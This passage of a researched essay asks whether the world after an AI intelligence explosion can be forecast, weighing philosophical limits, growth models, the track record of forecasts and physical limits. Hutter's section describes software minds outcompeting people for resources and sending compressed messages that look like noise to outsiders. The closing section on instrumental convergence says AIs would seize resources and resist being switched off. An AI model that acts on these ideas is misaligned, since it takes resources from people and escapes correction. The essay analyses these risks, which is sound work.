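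Forecasts also change what people know. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and repair it. A published forecast of harm from AI could turn out wrong in the same way, if people read it and prevent what it describes.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's argument in 1981, starting from one of Popper's examples. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that the prediction has gone wrong, because the wheel now exists as an idea. To predict an invention, one has to describe it, and describing a radically new concept is the same as inventing it.

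MacIntyre limited this to *radically* new concepts. Jules Verne could foresee flying machines because anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can put them together. A machine that designs better machines also combines existing concepts, which is why Good could describe one in 1965. But some of what such machines would invent may depend on concepts that nobody has yet, and so could not be foreseen in this way.

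MacIntyre's second argument came from mathematics. Alonzo Church had given strong reasons to think that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the formula has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could ever predict which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years, even if it had to identify only some of them. This inference goes too far, because Church's result rules out only a method that is right about every formula. A program could still search through all the short proofs, list the theorems it found, and forecast quite safely that mathematicians would soon prove them.

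Neither argument rules out forecasting rates and limits. MacIntyre himself considered it a known regularity of social life that adding qualified scientists to a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, and we can know that without knowing the solution. Similarly, an engineer who can't describe the next heat engine can still rule out one that runs in a cycle and turns all its heat into work.

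### A century in a decade

Hanson had complained that Vinge never explained why so much change would come so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, offer an explanation, and it is a forecast of a rate. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once the two are equal in size, total effort should therefore rise very steeply. To turn effort into technology they use a standard model from the economics of growth:

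$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its level, *S* is the number of researchers and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work, and *β* at 2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. When the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Ten times that rate requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in researchers (10 to the power of 1/0.75), followed by growth of 40% a year to maintain the new rate. Over ten years, the number of researchers rises about 620-fold. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress.

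The model treats research as pure thinking, but real research also needs laboratories and experiments that must be done in sequence, such as drug trials in people. A footnote gives a harsher version of the model, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining work can't be done in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then produces technological growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the roughly 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, and this version doesn't account for easy ideas running out. The paper concedes that the case "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions.

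They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because machines could plan experiments extremely well and replace some of them with simulations. They also argue that fast fields could make up for slow ones in the average. That works for an average, but a forecaster needs to know which fields are fast. A world with a century's progress in mathematics and ten years' progress in medicine would be very different from one where all fields had advanced at the same rate.

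To show what such a pace would be like, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Around 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If every process sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people would still think and learn at their old speed, so the paper offers a second picture, in which technology changes at its historical pace and everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

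Suppose a forecaster can make useful predictions up to ten years ahead at today's pace of change. (The ten years is only an example, and the range of real forecasters has to be judged from their record.) If change becomes ten times faster and the forecaster can still predict through only the same amount of change, the range shrinks to one year. More generally, a forecaster who can predict through *K* years of change at today's pace can see *K*/*s* years ahead when change is *s* times faster.

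For someone forecasting from before the transition, if the pace stays the same for five years and then rises tenfold, the first five years use up half of *K*. The other half lasts only six months, so the forecaster can see five and a half years ahead. A forecaster twice as good, with *K* at 20, can see six and a half. Doubling the skill adds only one year, which may be why the future can look like a wall to people who expect a fast transition. They could be quite good at forecasting and still find that all their forecasts fail at about the same date.

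The calculation assumes that only accumulated change limits foresight, that everything relevant speeds up together, and that the forecaster's tools do not improve. Better tools would raise *K*, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast better than the best people. Many things would also keep their old pace, so a ten-year forecast about them would still cover only ten years' worth of change. A child born on the first day of the fast decade would be ten at the end of it, unless somebody had found and used a way to change human growth. Light would still take more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Even a probe at 99% of the speed of light would need around a decade to reach the ten closest star systems, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures. Some institutions also keep fixed schedules. The American drug regulator would still have to announce its advisory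 meetings at least 15 days beforehand, unless people changed the rule.

Under the heading "Unknown unknowns", the same paper says that its long list of coming challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". It considers new concepts even harder to foresee. It says that a breakthrough in a subject that is clearly not yet fully understood, such as quantum gravity, consciousness or ethics, could overturn how people think about everything else on the list. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century's ideas would have missed many of the most important ones.

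This applies MacIntyre's point to a specific time. It suggests that the probability a forecaster reserves for "something nobody has thought of" should grow with the amount of research rather than the number of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse still forecast particular challenges, such as new weapons and disputes over resources in space, and recommended preparations for them.

### Small causes and coarse features

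Some futures are hard to predict even when nobody learns anything new. In an 1873 essay on determinism and free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable when an infinitely small difference in its present state can make a finite difference later. Nobody can predict such a system reliably, because no measurement is perfectly accurate. A modern example is a pinball, whose path even a superintelligence couldn't predict after a dozen bounces. Maxwell called points of instability "singular points", and his examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, the spark that starts a forest fire, and the spore that blights all the potatoes. He thought that beings of higher rank have more singular points.

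Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites Maxwell's essay as an early source for the idea that the outcome of the singularity is practically impossible to foresee. Maxwell's own conclusion was more moderate. He wrote that singular points are isolated and form "no appreciable fraction of the continuous course of our existence". He therefore thought that people could often predict human conduct, especially when using statistics for crowds or when an individual's character is settled. Even at a singular point, the possibilities may be few. A rock on a watershed will end up in one of two valleys, and someone with a map can describe both. Transpolitica makes a similar point with a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where we can predict that the result will be terrible without knowing when the bomb will go off.

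The transition might still bring singular points closer together. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Had the crisis unfolded ten times faster, he would have had less than an hour to do it. Small causes would also matter for longer if the transition led to lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes almost impossible to change. A mistake that later generations would have corrected could then be permanent. This sensitivity to small causes makes the outcome harder to forecast before lock-in, but afterward the locked feature is easier to predict than almost anything in politics today.

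A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it does is to run it. This is an obstacle even for an observer who knows the starting state and the rules perfectly. Israeli and Goldenfeld found, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that such processes can still be predictable in outline. They studied rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random.

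For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the information in each block, and looked for a second rule describing how the blocks change. Simplifying the cells this way and then running the second rule always had to give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146 is their best example. Its patterns look random, but if one groups the cells in threes and counts a group as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow rule 128. Under rule 128 a cell stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so a solid run of 1s shrinks from both ends at a steady rate. An observer who couldn't predict the fine pattern could still calculate exactly how long a large solid region would last.

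The 240 successes are less encouraging than they sound. Some of the blurred rules are as complicated as the originals. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof only for rule 110, and the simple description they found for that rule is trivial. It predicts only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first step. They could not tell whether the 16 failures were due to a lack of computing power or a deeper obstacle. Their result shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictable features of a society will be the ones people care about, such as whether they are alive and free.

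### Watching from outside, living inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what people would see if they watched an intelligence explosion as it happened. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world on ever faster computers. He called these minds "insiders" and ordinary people who have not been sped up "outsiders."

If the computers improve without taking up more matter, outsiders can at first record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up. They can still monitor "coarse statistical or thermodynamical properties", presumably including how much heat the machines give off, but Hutter doubted that they would recognise what they were seeing as intelligence, because a society with good reasons to save memory would compress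 its messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks just like random noise. If the computers take up more and more matter instead, outsiders have the more urgent problem of competing with the insiders for resources. Hutter expected them to lose and eventually to have nowhere to flee.

If their minds and virtual surroundings speed up by the same factor, insiders might notice no change except that the world outside appears to slow down. Hutter remarked that this reverses what happens at a black hole, where a distant observer sees the falling astronaut slow down. If the extra computing power goes into adding more insiders, no single mind gets faster, though their society as a whole might become more intelligent. He concluded that an intelligence explosion "might be unobservable", because outsiders would lose track of it and insiders would not notice it.

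Hutter called these cases caricatures, and a real transition would probably mix minds of many speeds. The argument from noise is also weaker than it looks, because outsiders who couldn't read any of the machines' messages could still learn a lot from what the machines did, for instance by counting factories and power stations. Hutter also allowed that intelligence may have an upper limit. If people were not too far below it, which he thought unlikely, outsiders could replay the recordings slowly and understand them.

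His comparison does correct the calculation about the shrinking forecast, because foresight depends on how fast the world changes relative to how fast the forecaster thinks. An insider who thinks ten times faster in a world that changes ten times faster can see one calendar year ahead, but that year feels like ten. So foresight shrinks mainly for people who have not sped up and for anyone who has to make the forecast before the speedup.

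### What is new about the transition

To support the event horizon thesis, an argument must show how this change differs from earlier ones, and most of these arguments don't. Popper's, MacIntyre's and Maxwell's reasoning applied in 1700 as much as it does now, and irreducible processes, if nature contains them, have always existed. People lived with all these limits and still got some forecasts right. MacIntyre even thought that computers able to imitate a wide range of human behaviour would be equally unable to predict their own radical inventions, so by his reasoning a superintelligence would have the same limit.

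A faster pace is not entirely new either. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years or so since the Industrial Revolution. That last change was a sixtyfold speed-up, much larger than the tenfold one that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. But it took generations, and the people who lived through it ran the new economy themselves. Hutter describes a world that moves too fast for outsiders even to keep records, and a gap that large between the speed of events and the people trying to follow them would be new.

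Another difference is that some of the regularities forecasters rely on may no longer hold, because they depend on people. MacIntyre listed four sources of predictability in social life: shared timetables, statistical patterns, the laws of nature, and known causes and effects in society. Shared timetables exist largely because people sleep, eat and travel to work at similar times. The statistical patterns describe human populations, and Maxwell's confidence about crowds is best justified when individual quirks cancel out. A million copies of one program share the same quirks, so a small cause that leads one copy to make a mistake may lead all of them to make it at once. The laws of nature would hold whoever was in charge. Some social regularities might hold as well, if they depend on scarcity and competition rather than on anything peculiar to people. Hutter relied on one of these when he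 predicted that minds that seek computing power would come to outnumber those that don't.

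## How good is the record of long-range and AI forecasts?

Short-range forecasts are plentiful and, on the whole, good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four crowd-forecasting platforms, with outcomes that came hours to years after the forecasts. Events given a particular probability happened about that often, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas tended to be too high or too low. There is much less evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

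Luke Muehlhauser explained why the accuracy of long-range forecasts is hard to judge in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). Most of the arguments he had seen relied on anecdotes, either old forecasts that now look prescient or ones that failed. A proper experiment would test several methods on many forecasts of different kinds, and researchers would have to wait at least ten years for each result. The alternative is to score forecasts that people made long ago for other purposes, but many of these are too vague to count as right or wrong, and others are precise but can't be checked because the necessary information is secret, untrustworthy or missing.

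### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly for events one to five years ahead. They did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a rule that extended past rates of leader turnover, policy change and economic movement. Tetlock rejects the claim, often made by reviewers, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. He also denies that the book showed forecasts beyond five years to be futile, since it had no data on them.

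But Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions, and by 2022 the 10-year and 25-year deadlines had all passed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. Most people spent about an hour on the weapons questions. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second had worked on nuclear weapons professionally.

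Over 25 years, the answer was yes to only 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (India once, and Pakistan and North Korea in both years) and 9 of the 40 border questions. A forecaster could therefore get a low (better) Brier score by predicting that nothing would change. A fairer benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who knew the overall frequency of change in advance and gave it as the probability every time.

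| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others | Always the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons more than halved the error of this imaginary rival. Specialists in border disputes beat it by about a quarter, but did no better than people from other fields. Error also grew two and a half times faster on borders than on weapons as the forecasts reached further ahead. At 25 years, the border forecasters had lost most of their advantage. The line Tetlock and colleagues fitted puts their error score at roughly 0.155, while always giving the true 25-year frequency would have scored about 0.17.

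The same results look better when measured by how often forecasters rated a country that went nuclear as more likely to do so than one that didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists were right 97% of the time and others 89%, even at 25 years. The article suggests that the questions were fairly easy, the forecasters unusually gifted, or both.

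Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance, and the samples were tiny. The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. When the researchers rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead grew, and when they supposed a nuclear war, it disappeared. The study shows that some people could forecast 25 years ahead on some questions. But those questions were about things that seldom change, and a fast transition would leave fewer such things.

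In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported that fewer than half had arrived on time. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted pocket telephones, but they also predicted artificial moons to light large areas at night, which never appeared. Their forecasts in computing and communications did better, with about 80% coming true. Albright attributed this to steady trends in those fields, where components had been getting cheaper and more powerful for decades. This fits the earlier argument that people can forecast rates better than particular inventions, and suggests that technology forecasts are most reliable where an old trend continues.

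### What people expected of AI

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall.

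Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Across the AI results that came about, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

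The two groups also disagreed about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The experts did better on the benchmarks, but they may not be more accurate about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how fast a technology will improve and still be wrong about what it will do to people. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet.

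Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had already solved 94% by September 2026.

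Todd traces his early errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends. He had also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Both mistakes came from extending a line on a chart, and neither required a gap in intelligence or an unimaginable concept.

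Forecasters have erred in both directions. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected the best score on one programming benchmark to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. They therefore predicted how little the economy would change in the first few years better than they predicted what AI could do. That pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions will set the pace of change, but it may not last if AI starts doing the institutions' work.

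Lists of hits and misses are less informative when the forecasts have no probabilities, because anyone can get a perfect record by predicting only the obvious. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 full hits, 13 partial ones and 23 misses, but whether that is good depends on how surprising the forecasts were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, three were on track, one was clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), and four were still open or too early to judge.

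### Two stories by the same forecaster

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. The forecast included training runs costing a hundred million dollars, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that do better by reasoning in steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date could take the forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it was published.

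Other parts of the story were wrong. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would reach the level of human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a program from Meta came close in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force, but the AI blog Second Thoughts quotes one of his later co-authors as admitting that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". He predicted the technology better than its effects on society. People remember his story because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has counted the stories from 2021 whose predictions didn't.

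Kokotajlo had meant to continue the most admired forecast of AI progress to human-level AI and beyond, but by his own account he "chickened out" and published only the part up to 2026. OpenAI hired him the year after it was published, and he could no longer speculate freely in public, which helps explain why he published no sequel until he left.

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

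Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, grades the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If something takes twelve months in reality and six in the scenario, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. On the programming benchmark that the survey had also overestimated, the scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The overall pace is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half the weight then falls on computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions.

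*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. It also listed errors that changing the pace would not fix. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, although it does so in the scenario, and survey results on public concern had barely changed. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic to calculate that help from AI was speeding up research 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

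METR's estimate is uncertain, and *AI 2027* has done well for such a detailed story. Its authors know the subject as well as anyone, yet their expectations moved later during 2025 and sharply earlier in 2026. In February Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. By November he and all his co-authors thought an AI that could replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. If their estimate of the starting date can shift by a year or more within nine months, their forecasts of what follows should have wide margins of error.

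The thirty years Vinge gave in 1993 ran out in 2023, but his wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left. Lifland and colleagues give chances between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A correct forecast from 1993 would be impressive, even with a 25-year range. It would support Vinge's judgement about when the change comes, but not his separate claim that nobody can see past it.

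### Machines as forecasters

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better at forecasting than the best people, and it has nearly caught up with them on short-range questions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the following season, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot that season, down from nine the season before.

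The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a different benchmark. Good Judgment disputes what that benchmark measures, objecting in *Not So Fast* that a sports database or climate record can resolve many of its questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined questions for which forecasters had been given a betting market's price, and found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten it.

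At least one human forecaster has changed his mind about language models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close to doing so, and a bot was then leading Metaculus's summer cup. He works with a company that builds such systems.

The Metaculus questions resolved within months, so these results aren't evidence about long-range forecasting. Asking a current model to forecast the twentieth century wouldn't be a fair test, because its training data covers that period. A fair test would need either a model trained only on older texts or a wait of ten or twenty-five years, like Tetlock's.

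Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to a period of rapid change, partly because it relies on favoring the status quo. Metaculus's instructions for its own bots say that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is excellent advice for questions about the next three months, and it would also have worked well for questions about borders from 1997 to 2022. A bot that had learned this habit from thousands of ordinary questions would have been rewarded for it nearly every time, but in a decade with a century's worth of change, the habit would cause systematic errors.

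Even doubling a forecaster's skill would add little foresight once change becomes much faster. Machine forecasters would be more useful during the transition, when they could revise thousands of forecasts every day and people could act on the revisions. These revisions would help people cope with short foresight, but only if the systems were honest and people listened to them.

### What people foresaw of earlier revolutions

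No one has yet scored a forecast made before a transition of this kind about the world after it. Every question in these studies resolved while people still ran the world. The closest precedents are the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superhuman AI to have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution.

We have no record of what the first farmers expected, so there are no forecasts to score. Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, thousands of years before writing. The change was also so slow that hardly anyone could have noticed it within a lifetime.

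We have plenty of forecasts from the Industrial Revolution. The leading economists had a good theory of the economy that was being replaced, but they did not foresee that growth would continue. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first went into commercial use. Smith knew Watt, but the steam engine appears in his book mainly in a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve to save himself work. Smith expected a country's growth to stop once it had all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed. Malthus and David Ricardo also expected the limits of the land to end growth, even though factories were already running when they wrote.

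Other forecasters got more right. In a poem of 1791, the physician Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", which it did within about forty years. He also expected steam to carry people through the air, but aeroplanes used a different kind of engine. In 1830, the historian Thomas Macaulay suggested that fifty million people might live in Britain and Ireland in 1930, about twice as many as in his own day, and that they would be better fed, clothed and housed. The population was about 49 million, and living standards had improved in all three ways. He also pictured everyone travelling by steam, with railways as the only highways, but by 1930 Britain had more than a million cars. His most interesting guess was that every house would have machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered". He could not have described a radio, but he was right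 that houses would contain something like it.

These are anecdotes of the kind Muehlhauser warned about, picked by people who know how things turned out. They do show that people could guess some things well despite a large jump in the rate of growth. Macaulay did best on population and living standards, where he could extend a trend, and worst on particular machines. He also had the advantage of writing decades into the change, when railways were already opening. A forecaster today would not have the same advantage until AI was already transforming the economy, and might then have only months to use the forecast.

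The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is weakest on who makes the decisions. The people of 1930 had the same bodies as Macaulay's neighbours and wanted much the same food, clothes and houses, and people still decided what the new machines would produce. Macaulay's best forecasts depended on these things staying the same. They might stay the same after an intelligence explosion too, but we can't learn from the Industrial Revolution how well anyone would forecast if they didn't.

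## What can be predicted about the world afterwards?

A forecast of the world after an intelligence explosion can't assume, as Macaulay's did, that people will stay much the same. It has to be based on something that would be true whoever or whatever was in charge. The laws of physics are the safest basis. Forecasters have also used the needs shared by agents with different goals, competition, the values of the people who build superintelligence, and the chance that somebody will make those values permanent.

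### Limits that hold for any mind

Nielsen argued in 1998 that people can rule out some achievements without knowing what anyone will invent. If special relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have no evidence that either is possible. He therefore expected the speed of light to limit even an AI that dominated the Earth. People on Earth would wait more than eight years for a settlement around even the nearest star beyond the Sun to answer a question, so no government here could run the settlement day to day.

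Known physics probably implies more limits that nobody has noticed yet. In 1982, two groups proved that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Vinge once suggested that any goal would be attainable after the singularity if a human could state it and measure success objectively, but in his reply to Nielsen he accepted that some clear goals would still be unattainable.

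Mathematics also limits what can be predicted. In one of Nielsen's examples, a computer receives a short description of an enormous circuit and must work out the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can do this efficiently, so even modest cases would need more time and memory than anyone will have. Such proofs apply only to the kinds of computer they describe, but Nielsen added that this one also covers quantum computers, which no one had proved in 1998.

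Many of the limits computer scientists work with are unproven assumptions, and in October 2026 several of them turned out to be false. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis set the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps, even if it has no extra overheads.

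The earlier theorems about these problems are still true. One shows that 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps for any method that can only test whether combinations of three of the numbers are above, below or equal to zero. That theorem doesn't apply to the new algorithm, because it turns the problem into one of counting triangles in a network and then uses matrix multiplication.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that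 this gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The best algorithms for that problem still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

About two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had drafted a note on why he believed these assumptions. He published it unrevised in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were his own opinion and that many people had tried and failed to find anything faster, which he admitted was "not mathematical evidence". Three of his four favourite hardness assumptions had now turned out false and one true. He suggested 1.5 as the next limit on the exponent for 3SUM, at least until an AI beats that too.

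Four cases are too few to give a rate, and two of the refutations came from a single algorithm, so they count as one event. AI has also proved that one assumed limit is real. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a conjecture from the late 1970s that the permanent of a matrix is hard to calculate by adding and multiplying. But the refutations show a weakness in assumed limits. The main evidence for such a limit is that clever people have tried and failed to beat it, and that evidence is weakest about what a cleverer mind could do. In this case people were still well short of the limits of their own ability. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

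Computer scientists are already replacing the lost assumptions with others. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) shows that many geometry problems remain hard if a newer hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis is also unproven.

Physical laws can't be proved as mathematical theorems can, but they deserve more trust than these hypotheses did. Physicists have used relativity to make thousands of precise predictions, any of which could have failed. A better theory might still replace it in conditions that nobody has tested.

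A stronger objection is that the limits leave too much open. Nielsen himself said that the ones he listed were arguably not so interesting. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a forecaster who knows this limit on solar power still can't predict to within a factor of a billion how much anyone will use.

### Goals that need the same things

An agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, and Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence. An AI that wants to cure diseases, prove theorems or fill the universe with park benches (Bostrom's example) can do more of it with more energy and matter, and can't continue if someone switches it off. The same applies to people because, as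 MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), keeping power helps someone protect or promote their values, whatever they are.

In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival.

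If superintelligences do that, it is puzzling that astronomers see no sign of one. The physicist Enrico Fermi famously asked where all the aliens are. Vinge had suggested that civilisations past their own singularity might be too strange for anyone to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this because even a very strange mind would have uses for matter. In his replies, Vinge conceded that self-destruction explains the lack of signs better than the singularity does.

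The empty sky is weaker evidence against Bostrom's forecast than it seems. Suppose a wave sets out from a star 1,000 light years away at 99% of the speed of light. Its first light takes 1,000 years to reach us and the wave itself takes 1,010, so astronomers would have ten years to notice it. Places that such a wave reached long ago may have no astronomers left. We would also expect to see nothing if hardly anyone else had built a superintelligence, or if many had and none of them expanded. Because the empty sky fits both explanations, it should lower confidence in the forecast somewhat. MacAskill evidently does not consider it decisive, since he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region if life on Earth died out.

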